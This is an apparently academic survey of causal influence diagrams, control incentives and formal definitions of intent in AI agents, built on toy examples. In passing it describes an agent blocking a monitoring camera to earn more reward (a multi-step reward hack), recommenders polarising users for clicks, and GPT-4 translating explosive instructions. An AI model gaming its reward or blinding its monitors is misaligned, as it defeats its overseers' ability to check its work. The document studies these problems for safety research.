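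### Sign and strength

Because arrows have neither sign nor size, a graph can't distinguish a worrying incentive from a negligible one. Suppose a recommender's posts determine whether a user's opinions become moderate or polarised. The user clicks with probability 0.5 if they are moderate and 0.5 + k if they are polarised. The arrows are the same for every value of k:

| k | What the recommender does | Clicks lost per post if opinions alone were the opposite |
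|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Polarises | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | Polarises | 0.001 |
| −0.4 | Moderates | 0.4 |

The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions in all three cases. A designer would worry about the first case far more than about the second, and might welcome the third.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't compare the strength of incentives. Carey found this limiting in practice when he studied how to shut AI systems down safely, because safety depended on exactly how one variable responded to another. He recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. He thinks the rules are most useful to experts who know which variables affect which but not by how much. If those experts had plenty of experimental data, they might be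 able to measure the property they care about directly.

### Missing arrows and merged variables

A missing path rules out an incentive only if the graph is correct. Let D be 1 if a recommender shows polarising posts and 0 otherwise, and let the user's opinions be X = D. In one model the number of clicks is U = X + D, and in another it is U = 2D. Every policy gives the same joint distribution of posts, opinions and clicks in both models. But if the posts were polarising (D = 1) and the opinions were what they would have been after moderate posts (X = 0), there would be one click in the first model and two in the second. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions only in the first model.

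A designer who can predict clicks perfectly from the posts might leave out the arrow X → U. If the first model is the true one, the graph without that arrow wrongly rules out the incentive. Data on how users respond to different posts would not reveal the mistake, no matter how much was collected. Detecting it would require changing opinions independently of the posts.

Everitt and colleagues use these two formulas to show why they require every arrow outside the decision to be causal. The graph without X → U meets Heckerman and Shachter's weaker standard, which requires only the causal relationships needed to work out the effects of the available decisions. Heckerman and Shachter see this as an advantage because a decision maker doesn't have to find a causal explanation for every dependency. The two graphs are equally good for choosing posts and differ only in what they imply about how the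 posts get clicks.

Everitt and colleagues also state that X has positive value of control in the first model. This is true only if X can take values above 1. If X can only be 0 or 1, the recommender already gets the maximum of two clicks, so its value of control is zero.

An unnecessary arrow is a less serious mistake under the directed-path rule, because adding arrows can create paths but never remove them. The extra arrow may falsely suggest an incentive, but it can't hide one, so a designer who is unsure about an arrow should include it. This advice doesn't hold for value of control, as shown by the forecast example in which Jones could also see the rain.

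False alarms can also occur when variables are too coarse. The directed-path rule ruled out an incentive to control either the mud on Jones's garden path or the rain. Suppose a modeller combines the two into a single variable, "conditions outside". The decision affects this variable because the sprinkler makes mud, and the variable affects the grass because it includes rain. The new graph therefore has a path from the decision through "conditions outside" to utility, even though the decision affects only the mud, which Jones doesn't care about. Splitting the variable back into mud and rain removes the false path.

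Merging variables doesn't remove any real paths, but it can make the graph unusable by creating a cycle. If the modeller combined the forecast with the wet grass, for example, the new variable would have an arrow to the decision and the decision would have an arrow back to it.

The arrows into utility nodes matter just as much, and modellers often draw them by intuition. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) proposes a systematic procedure that divides the agent's total value into local terms, each of which depends on one variable and that variable's direct effects. Every term that isn't always zero becomes a utility node, with arrows from the variables it depends on. A variable without a term of its own may still matter through what it causes. The procedure needs a suitable causal graph of the other variables to start from, and it can't correct mistakes in that graph.

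### Two drawings of one learner

A graph with the right arrows can still be misleading if the modeller chooses the agent poorly. Carey illustrates this with an example he credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner learns to predict the reward each action will bring, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose it acts once and has two actions. Action 1 leads to a good next state with probability 0.9, and action 0 does so with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 otherwise. After training, the system predicts a reward of 0.9 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 0, so it takes action 1.

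In Carey's first drawing, the whole system is the agent and its utility is the actual reward. A path runs from the action through the next state to the reward. If the action stayed the same but the next state took the value it would have had under action 0, the expected reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

In the second drawing, the agent is only the part of the system that picks the action, and its utility is the predicted reward. That prediction depends on the current state and the action, and no arrow runs to it from the next state. Changing the next state alone would leave the prediction at 0.9, so the agent has no incentive to control the next state.

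Both graphs describe the same system taking the same action. In the second, the next state is formally a side effect, but Carey points out that any harm the system does through that state may still be finely tuned to its objective. The second graph omits the training that produced the system's predictions. If action 0 had usually led to the good state, training would have produced different predictions and the system would have taken action 0.

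### Finding the agent by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a way to find such hidden dependencies. They give each variable in the graph a companion variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its parents. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

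The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that learned of the change would start to go left. If they moved the cheese only once, after the mouse had settled into a habit, the mouse would still go right because the change would not last long enough for it to learn.

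Kenton and colleagues use two tests to decide what kind of node each variable is:

- A decision's mechanism responds to changes in the mechanisms of other variables, but stops responding if the decision no longer affects anything. The mouse would have no reason to adapt if its choice made no difference to where it went.
- A utility is a variable whose mechanism the agent still responds to when the variable no longer affects anything else. The mouse's position fails this test. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice, so it cares about position only as a means.

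These tests provably recover the correct graph under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and that experimenters can impose any function on any variable. The tests are much easier to run in a software simulation than in the real world.

By this definition, a machine learning policy is generally an agent only together with the process that trained it. The policy usually stays fixed after training, so on its own it wouldn't adapt if its actions began to have different effects.

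Kenton and colleagues apply their tests to an actor-critic system, a close relative of the Q-learner, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. Christiano had told them of a reasonable-looking single-agent graph of this system in which neither the state nor the reward has an instrumental control incentive, even though the system as a whole clearly works to influence both. Using the tests, they find two agents with different utilities. The directed-path rule covers only single-agent graphs, so it doesn't apply to this detailed graph. A coarser graph that leaves out some of the variables has one agent, and there the rule implies, as expected, that there may be an incentive on the state and the reward.

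They conclude that we can trust the graphical rules only when no mechanisms except those of decisions respond to other mechanisms. Carey's second drawing of the Q-learner doesn't meet this condition. In that drawing, the predicted reward is a utility rather than a decision, but training makes its mechanism respond to how actions affect the next state.

The condition also matters for a remedy that Everitt and colleagues proposed for recommenders, which is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. The graph then has no path from the posts through the user's changed opinions to utility. But suppose the designers trained the click model on data about users whose opinions the posts had already changed. If posts changed opinions differently, the click model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. This wouldn't happen if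 the designers built the click model so that it didn't depend on how posts change opinions. The same graph fits both systems, which Kenton and colleagues consider a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from the graph alone. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, but the graph doesn't guarantee this.

The tests still leave the modeller to decide which variables to include. If a utility is missing from the list, the tests label its parents as utilities instead, and if a decision is missing, they label its children as decisions. The tests can also fail when their assumptions don't hold. For example, they treat a human and a robot assistant with the same utility as a single agent. If two agents each affect only the other's utility, the tests can miss one of them.

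Carey replies that the approach is still sensitive to whether the modeller counts something as a mechanism or an ordinary variable, and he calls for more research on this. The tests therefore rule out the second drawing of the Q-learner only if the modeller treats the learned prediction function as a mechanism that training can change. A modeller who treated that function as a fixed part of the machine would find no such dependence, and the two drawings would still conflict.

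### When the arrows themselves change

A causal influence diagram has one fixed set of arrows, and Everitt and colleagues note that such diagrams can't easily represent causal relationships that change over time. Some changes are easy to model. Suppose a neighbour sometimes shuts off Jones's water, and Jones can see whether the valve is open. The modeller can add the valve as a variable that affects the grass. When the valve is shut, Jones has no incentive on the grass, just as when the pipe was loose. When it is open, he may have one. The graph contains the path from his decision through the grass to utility in both cases, so the directed-path rule doesn't distinguish them, but the definition does.

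Other changes can make an earlier verdict wrong. For example, lecturers might start acting on the university's grade predictions only after the system has been in use for a while. A graph that covers both periods needs the arrow from prediction to grade from the start, so its designers have to foresee the change.

A single acyclic graph can't represent cases where the direction of causation varies. Suppose Ann and Ben meet at a café, where whoever arrives first picks a table and the other joins them. Whose table determines the other's depends on who arrives first, and a graph with both arrows would have a cycle. The modeller could instead use the variables "the first person's table" and "the second person's table", but could then no longer ask directly about an incentive on Ann's table. Carey suggests that probability trees or game trees may suit such cases better because they give each possible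 order of events its own branch, but graphical rules for incentives in these trees remain a task for future research.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) models agents that act repeatedly and can't fully observe their surroundings. It represents changes in the environment as interventions on a causal model, and the agent tracks how likely each version of the environment and each state is. If these are soft interventions as defined earlier, they can remove an arrow by making a function ignore one of its inputs, but they can't add an arrow that the modeller left out.

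## Control incentives when there are several decisions

The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers an agent that makes a single decision. When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one decision can depend on what it does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock. An agent sets two dials, each to a digit from 0 to 9. The code is 9, 9, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise.

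If the first dial shows 9, the agent should set the second dial to 9. Its utility would fall from 1 to 0 if only the second dial changed, to the digit it would have shown under another decision. So the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial at its second decision. But if the first dial shows 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second dial shows, so the agent has no such incentive.

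The incentive disappears only if the first dial never shows 9. If the agent sets the first dial at random, setting the second to 9 opens the lock one time in ten, so the incentive remains. If both dials show 8, the agent has no incentive on either, because changing one dial alone never opens the lock. An agent that learns by adjusting one decision at a time could therefore stay at 8, 8 indefinitely.

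Some ways of cheating have the same structure. *MONA* defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone. In one of its test environments, an agent gets a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box. But it has an incentive to control the camera's view only if its later actions would push in more than one box, because otherwise blocking the camera gains nothing.

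### Fixing the other decisions

To apply the single-decision definition, Carey picks one decision and fixes the rules that the agent follows at all the others. A fixed rule turns observations into a decision just as a chance node's function turns its parents' values into its own value. The other decisions therefore become chance nodes, and we can test for the incentive as before. Because the result can depend on the rules we fix, Carey defines four versions of the incentive at a given decision:

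- A-pre-optimal: the incentive is present for all policies.
- A-optimal: it is present for all optimal policies.
- E-optimal: it is present for at least one optimal policy.
- E-pre-optimal: it is present for at least one policy, optimal or not.

"A" stands for "all" and "E" for "exists". The two optimal versions suit an agent that has finished training, while the pre-optimal versions also consider agents that still make poor choices elsewhere. Each version implies the next:

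A-pre-optimal ⟹ A-optimal ⟹ E-optimal ⟹ E-pre-optimal.

An incentive that is present for all policies is present for all optimal policies. Because at least one optimal policy exists, the incentive is then present for some optimal policy. It is therefore present for some policy, which is the condition in the last version.

The only optimal policy for Carey's lock is to set both dials to 9, so the incentive on the second dial is A-optimal, and hence also E-optimal and E-pre-optimal. It isn't A-pre-optimal, because it disappears when the first dial shows 8. Changing what the lock pays shows that none of the implications can be reversed:

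| Utility | A-pre-optimal | A-optimal | E-optimal | E-pre-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each dial that shows 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 for 9, 9 only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 for 9, 9 or any code starting with 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 for 9, 9 and 2 for any code starting with 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, an agent that sets the first dial to 0 has no use for the second dial, but one that sets the first dial to 9 relies on it. In the last row, every optimal policy starts with 0, so only an agent that chose badly at the first dial has the incentive at the second.

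Everitt, Fox and colleagues also consider treating the whole policy as one decision. The agent would then choose a two-digit code in a single step, so we would not have to hold anything fixed. However, we could no longer tell which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to. This approach would also misrepresent MONA, which trains each action only on its own immediate reward and approval. Treating a MONA agent's policy as one decision that maximises the sum of all its rewards would again count the paths from early actions through later states to later rewards.

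### What the directed-path rule still excludes

The directed-path rule remains sound with several decisions. We pick a decision, treat the others as chance nodes, and look for a directed path from the chosen decision through X to a utility node. Carey proves that if there is no such path, all four versions of the incentive on X are absent. It is enough to exclude the E-pre-optimal version, since the others imply it. Fixing any rules at the other decisions gives a single-decision model with the graph we just checked, and the single-decision theorem excludes the incentive from every such model.

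The rule is also complete for the E-pre-optimal version, because we can choose any policies for the other decisions, including ones that copy a value along the path. The optimal versions are harder, because an optimal agent may have no reason to copy the value.

Suppose Jones hears the forecast in the evening and writes himself a note. In the morning he reads the note and decides whether to run the sprinkler. A directed path runs from his evening decision through the note, the sprinkler and the grass to his utility, so the directed-path rule allows an incentive on the note.

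If he still remembers the forecast in the morning, he learns nothing new from the note. One optimal policy is to ignore the note and follow the forecast from memory, so the incentive on the note is not A-optimal. It is E-optimal, because another optimal policy is to write down the forecast and follow the note. Under that policy, a wrong note on a day with a dry forecast would lower his expected utility from 6 to 1.8.

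If he forgets the forecast overnight, he must rely on the note to reach his best expected utility of 6.3, because always running the sprinkler gives only 6.0. This makes the incentive A-optimal.

We can turn this difference into a stronger rule for the A-optimal version. We first delete the arrows from non-requisite observations into every decision, one at a time, until no such arrows are left. If the remaining graph has no directed path from the chosen decision through X to utility, then no model with the original graph has an A-optimal incentive on X. The proof takes one deleted arrow at a time and holds the rules at all the other decisions fixed. By the single-decision lemma about non-requisite observations, the agent then has an equally good rule that ignores that arrow's observation. Repeating this for each deleted arrow gives an optimal policy that uses only the remaining arrows, and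 under that policy the chosen decision can't affect utility through X.

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a similar condition for intentional manipulation. The influence must travel along a path on which every later decision has an observation worth using. Jones's note meets this condition only if he forgets the forecast.

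### Why a complete rule is harder to find

To prove a rule complete for the A-optimal version, we would need to find, for each graph the rule doesn't exclude, a model in which the incentive exists. The copying model from the single-decision case doesn't work when the path runs through a later decision, because the agent needs a reason to pass the value on at that decision.

Van Merwijk and colleagues found a way to supply such a reason in their work on the value of information. This card game is based on their construction. An agent sees a coin land on "left" or "right" and remembers the result. Two cards lie face down, each marked 0 or 1 at random, and the agent turns over one of them. It then names a position, left or right, and the number on the card there. It gets one point if the number is correct and another if the position matches the coin.

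The agent can be sure of getting a utility of 2 only by turning over the card that matches the coin and reporting what it sees. If only the other card were face up, the agent could report that card correctly for a utility of 1, or name the right position and guess the number for an average of 1.5. Both are less than 2, so at its first decision the agent has an A-optimal incentive on which card is face up. If its only task were to name the coin, it could do so from memory, and its first decision wouldn't matter.

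Van Merwijk and colleagues extended this method to any number of decisions, if the graph is soluble. A graph is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best rule for each without knowing which rules it followed at the earlier ones. An agent with perfect recall, which remembers all its earlier decisions and observations, always has a soluble graph. Jones's problem is soluble if he remembers the forecast, but not if he forgets it. He then can't interpret a tick on the note without knowing whether his evening rule used a tick for rain or for dry weather, so he has to choose the two rules together. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies a graphical test from game theory to a single agent to find which of its decisions rely on each other in this way.

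Van Merwijk and colleagues give a complete rule for the value of observing a chance node in soluble graphs, but leave instrumental control incentives and value of control to future work. For insoluble graphs, even the value of observation remains an open question. Carey, Lee and Evans study an example much like the forgetful Jones. An agent sees a fair coin at its first decision, sees only that decision at its second, and gets a utility of 1 for correctly naming the result. Seeing the first decision raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1, but no earlier criterion could settle whether such an observation can have value in this graph. They prove that such observations can have value in a wide class of similar graphs, but not that the strongest known criterion is complete. Carey's thesis, from the same year, gives complete rules for control incentives only in graphs with one decision.

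Value of control is easier to define with several decisions. Its definition already compares whole policies, so we don't have to hold any decision rules fixed or choose between four versions. The earlier soundness proof also carries over, so X has no value of control if it has no directed path to utility after we delete the arrows into each decision from its non-requisite observations. We again lack a proof of completeness.

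More recent research examines which variables an agent should control. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that leaving some variables to their natural causes can give a better policy than controlling every available one. Jones's forecast is one such variable, since he would do worse if he forced it to a constant.

### Other agents

Fixing the rules at all decisions but one is more questionable when other agents make some of those decisions, because they may change their policies in response. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) extends causal influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Analysts usually assume that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

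Other agents' goals can remove an incentive that the single-agent rule allows. Suppose Jones can ask his neighbour to run her sprinkler, which would wet his grass too. A directed path runs from his request through her decision and the grass to his utility. If we treat her decision as a chance node, she might do whatever he asks, so the rule allows a control incentive on her decision. But if she cares only about her own water bill, she leaves the sprinkler off whatever he says, so he has no such incentive. Carey expects that a rule for several agents could exclude some incentives of this kind.

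Strategic responses can also create an incentive where the graph shows no path. Suppose a council decides each day whether to send out a parking inspector, and a driver decides whether to pay without knowing if the inspector is out. Parking costs 2, which goes to the council. An inspection costs the council 1, and a driver caught without having paid is fined 10, which goes to the courts. No arrow leads from the inspection to the driver's decision, so the directed-path rule rules out a control incentive on payment. If the driver's behaviour were fixed, the council would save money by never inspecting. But a driver who can respond to that policy would never pay, and the council would get nothing.

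Now suppose the council publicly commits to inspecting on one day in four, chosen at random. Not paying would cost the driver 2.5 on average, so the driver pays, and the council gets 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 a day. The council inspects to make the driver pay, but inspecting has this influence through the driver's knowledge of the council's policy, which is not a variable in the graph. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) models commitments like this one, and lets the modeller specify which interventions each agent can take into account when choosing its policy.

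Hammond and colleagues show such routes by adding a node for each agent's decision rule, with arrows showing which rules respond to which. They give a sound and complete test for these arrows when every agent responds optimally to the others. This test does not provide a complete criterion for control incentives, and Carey leaves finding one to future work.

Knowledge of a policy can even reverse the effect of an action. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that hides information about software versions from a person. This leaves the person with less information if they don't know the assistant's policy, but if they do, they can learn something from the fact that the assistant hid it.

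Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that having more information can leave an agent worse off when others know the agent has it. The same is true of control. Suppose a shopkeeper's safe opens on a timer that she can't change, so robbers gain nothing by threatening her. If they learned that she could control the timer, they would have a reason to threaten her, so she might prefer not to have that control. Unlike an agent on its own, the shopkeeper can't avoid the loss by leaving the timer alone.

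## Incentives compared with intentions

When the morning forecast is rain, Jones has an instrumental control incentive on the grass, but he leaves the sprinkler off. He could affect his utility through the grass, yet it would be odd to say that he is trying to do anything to it. Definitions of intent address the further question of whether an agent made its choice partly in order to influence a variable.

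### Deleting part of the problem

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Hank can throw a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man instead. In another version, the side track loops back to the main track, so the diverted trolley will still reach the five unless hitting the man stops it. Most people find throwing the switch less acceptable in the loop version, although the same people live and die in both.

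Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, distinguish intended outcomes from side effects by deleting nodes from an influence diagram. They find Hank's best policy, delete some nodes and solve the diagram again. If the best policy changes, and deleting fewer of those nodes would not have changed it, Hank intended the outcomes at those nodes. On the ordinary side track, he would throw the switch even if the diagram left out the man, so the man's death is a side effect. He would not throw it if the diagram left out the five, because throwing it slightly lowers his utility, so he intends to save them. On the loop, the trolley has to hit the man to stop, so Hank intends the collision. He doesn't intend the death, because a collision that the man survived would stop the trolley just as well.

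They also asked 100 people about 11 arrangements of strangers and Hank's brother on the two tracks. Participants judged whether Hank threw the switch to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it to save those on the main track. With five adjustable parameters, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers. But all 11 arrangements used the ordinary side track, so the experiment mainly tested how people infer what Hank wants, not how they tell a means from a side effect.

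### Granting an effect or taking it away

Deleting a variable leaves it unclear what should happen to the variables that depend on it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) keeps every variable and fixes some of them at the values they would have had under the chosen action. If some other action would then be at least as good, the agent chose its action in order to influence those variables.

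Carey calls this additive intent, because it grants a worse policy an effect that it lacks. Let π* be the chosen policy and π′ an alternative with lower expected utility. There is additive intent to influence a variable by choosing π* over π′ if

E[U | π′, Z as under π*] ≥ E[U | π*],

where Z is a set of variables that includes the one in question, and no smaller part of Z satisfies the inequality. Carey adds an inverse, subtractive intent, which takes the effect away from the chosen policy:

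E[U | π*, Z as under π′] ≤ E[U | π′],

again with Z as small as possible. In both formulas the noise terms stay the same, as they do for the control incentive.

Suppose Jones follows the forecast instead of never running the sprinkler, and let Z contain only the wet grass. The grass is then wet on 85% of days, and he spends 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 a day on the sprinkler. If he never ran it, the grass would be wet on 40% of days and he would spend nothing.

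| Jones's policy | Grass as under | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | Follow the forecast | 8.5 − 2.2 = 6.3 |
| Never run the sprinkler | Never run the sprinkler | 4.0 |
| Never run the sprinkler | Follow the forecast | 8.5 |
| Follow the forecast | Never run the sprinkler | 4.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 |

Jones has additive intent because he would rather never run the sprinkler if the grass would be just as wet anyway (8.5 versus 6.3). He also has subtractive intent because he would do better to leave the sprinkler off if it stopped wetting the grass (4.0 versus 1.8). Both differences are 2.2, which is what he pays for water.

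The two forms agree here because Jones's utility is the sum of one term for the grass and another for the cost, but they can disagree when effects combine in other ways. In the earlier example, the patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. Suppose the doctor values recovery at 1 and the treatment itself at −0.5, so that treating the patient is worth 0.5 overall. Aspirin without treatment is worth nothing, so the doctor has no additive intent to influence the aspirin. Treatment without aspirin is worth −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing, so the doctor does have subtractive intent. Additive intent requires the effect on the variable to be enough without the rest of the decision, while subtractive intent requires that, without that effect, the decision would be no better than the alternative.

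### Minimal sets and alternatives

An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. If he puts the chance of jail at 10%, planting the bomb is worth 80 to him. He would not plant it if Rufus were going to die anyway, because he would gain the 100 without risking jail. He therefore intends Rufus's death. Guaranteeing both deaths would also stop him, but guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough, so the set of both deaths is not minimal and Sibella's death is a side effect.

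Now suppose he gains 50 from each death. Guaranteeing only one would give him 50 without the bomb, less than the 80 he expects from planting it. He would forgo the bomb only if both deaths were guaranteed. The two deaths together form a minimal set, so he intends both. If a definition tested each variable alone, neither death would count as intended.

Minimality can also exclude something the agent wants. Suppose studying has a utility of −1 for a student and brings good grades worth 10, which bring a job worth 10. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job as well, for a total of 20 without studying and 19 with it, so the grades alone are a minimal set. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get just 10 without studying, so she would still study. No minimal set therefore contains the job, and by this definition she doesn't intend to get one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner restore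 the intent by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment and assigning the value of the grades to it. They accept that intent depends on the choice of variables. On the looped track, for instance, Hank intends the death if a single variable stands for both the collision and the death.

Whether Jones intends to influence a variable also depends on which alternative policy his own is compared with. Following the forecast is worth 6.3, and running the sprinkler every day is worth 6.0. If daily watering left the grass only as wet as following the forecast does, it would be worth 8.5 − 4 = 4.5, still less than 6.3. So he has no additive intent to influence the grass when he chooses the forecast over daily watering, though wet grass is his reason for not leaving the sprinkler off altogether. His reason for not running it every day is the water bill. If the diagram includes the bill as a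 variable, he does intend to influence it, because daily watering at the lower bill would be worth 10 − 2.2 = 7.8, which is more than 6.3.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose a reference set of alternatives, such as doing nothing or doing what society considers moral. They require only that one alternative in the set become at least as good as the chosen action once the intended outcomes are guaranteed. With "never" and "always" in the set, Jones intends to influence both the grass and the bill. Carey requires the intent to hold against every alternative in the set, so Jones intends to influence neither. Additive intent is guaranteed to match the earlier definition only when there is a single alternative, though Carey presents the two as equivalent.

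### Particular outcomes on particular days

A surgeon performs a risky operation to influence whether a patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if it intends to affect the corresponding variable and the outcome is the best one it considers possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show how the 2018 definition of intention can go wrong. A recommender tries to maximise how long a user watches. Watch time is longest when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, which the recommender can't influence. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends only this outcome, not the ordinary viewing that its recommendations produce.

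Their own definition identifies the settings in which the agent intends an outcome, where a setting is one combination of values of all the noise terms. They fix a variable at the values it takes under the chosen policy, but only in some settings, and require both the set of variables and the sets of settings to be minimal. Jones's problem has four settings, one for each combination of weather and forecast. Compared with never running the sprinkler, his policy changes the grass in only one setting, when the forecast is dry and no rain comes. This happens on 45% of days, and wetting the grass on those days raises the value of the "never" policy from 4.0 to 8.5. He intentionally causes the grass to be wet only on those days, but not on the other 10% of days when he runs the sprinkler and it rains anyway.

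Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. They also say that their definition counts the necessary means to an intended end as intended. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. But the doctor is a counterexample to this second claim. Her patient would not recover without the aspirin, yet under the definition she intends the recovery and not the aspirin, because she has no option that skips only the aspirin.

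### Where intent and incentive come apart

Subtractive intent is the closer of the two to an instrumental control incentive. Both definitions start from the chosen policy and replace its effect on a variable with that of an alternative policy. The incentive exists if this replacement changes expected utility at all, while subtractive intent requires expected utility to fall to the alternative policy's level or below.

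Suppose polarising posts get a recommender five clicks directly and a sixth by changing the user's opinions, while moderate posts get none. If the opinions alone stayed moderate, clicks would drop from six to five, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on them. But five clicks is still more than moderate posts would get, so there is no subtractive intent. Moderate posts with polarised opinions would get only one click, so there is no additive intent either. This changes if the modeller adds a variable, such as the user's curiosity, through which polarising posts get the other five clicks. Curiosity and opinions are then a minimal set for both forms of intent, and the recommender intends to influence both. A designer who finds no intent to change opinions should check whether the diagram omits another route to utility.

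Intent also concerns one chosen policy and its alternatives, while an incentive must be present under every optimal policy. An agent that can reach its goal equally well through X or Y has no incentive on X alone, but if it chooses to act through X rather than do nothing, it intends to influence X. If X and Y were two ways of misleading a user, intent would identify the one the agent used.

The model used to assess intent represents the agent's beliefs, while the model used to assess an incentive represents the real environment. Suppose the sprinkler's pipe is loose and Jones doesn't know it. When the forecast is dry, he still runs the sprinkler to wet the grass. He has the intent without the incentive, because his decision doesn't actually affect the grass. Mistaken beliefs can also prevent an intent. In an old philosophical example, a man on his way to murder his uncle drives so nervously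 that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else.

### One rule for every definition

Despite these differences, a single-decision graph admits each form of intent on a variable exactly when the variable passes the directed-path rule. Ward and colleagues prove this for their definition, and Carey extends the result to subtractive intent.

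If X fails the rule, fixing it at its value under another policy leaves utility unchanged, as in the proof for incentives. Giving the worse policy the better policy's effect on X therefore doesn't raise its utility, and removing that effect from the better policy doesn't lower its utility. X also can't be a necessary member of a larger set, because any set that includes X and satisfies one of the inequalities would still satisfy it with X removed, and so isn't minimal.

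If X passes, the copying model, in which every variable on the path takes the decision's value, works again. Let π* choose 1 and π′ choose 0. Setting X to 1 under π′ raises utility from 0 to 1, matching π*, and setting X to 0 under π* lowers utility from 1 to 0, matching π′, so both forms of intent are present.

The shared rule is coarse because it checks only whether the decision could affect utility through the variable. The same rule applies to any concept that requires such an effect and is present in the copying model. A recommender that shows polarising posts in order to change opinions therefore can't be distinguished by the arrows alone from one that gains a single extra click that way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a missing path can still rule out an instrumental goal. To rule out intent, however, the graph has to show the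 situation as the agent sees it. When the pipe in Jones's garden is loose, an accurate graph has no path through the grass, but he still intends to wet it.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Since researchers usually can't inspect an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also define intent by behaviour. An experimenter guarantees the outcomes that the system's current policy brings about and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and guaranteeing only some of them would not have been enough, the system intended those outcomes. They prove that this test agrees with their first definition for a system that responds optimally to every intervention and drops its policy as soon as an alternative is equally good. For other systems, the test can give false positives. A thermostat would pass because it turns the heating off if something else keeps the room warm.

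Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents that earlier researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained on levels with the coin always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent had trained with coins in varied places. It stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it passed the test. Ward and colleagues did not check every minimal set, which would have been infeasible, so the first agent's behaviour shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

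They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the replies.

| Situation | Original reply | Outcome guaranteed | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Call emergency services and don't self-treat | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
| Instructions to make the user say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | User has already said "banana" | Agrees and stops hinting |
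| The same instructions | Hints at a yellow fruit | User has said "apple" | Keeps hinting |
| User asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | Translates them | User already knows how to make it | Refuses |

According to the test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help and to say "banana", but not "apple". In another exchange, the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", then towards "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Ward and colleagues treat getting the user to say "monkey" as an instrumental goal.

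The translation is harder to interpret. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised this from the start, and the explicit mention led it to put more weight on avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so it was not the pure intervention the definition requires. The same doubt applies to the ambulance sentence, which also tells GPT-4 that professional help is near. Both demonstrations are single exchanges with no success rates, so they can't show how reliably GPT-4 behaved this way.

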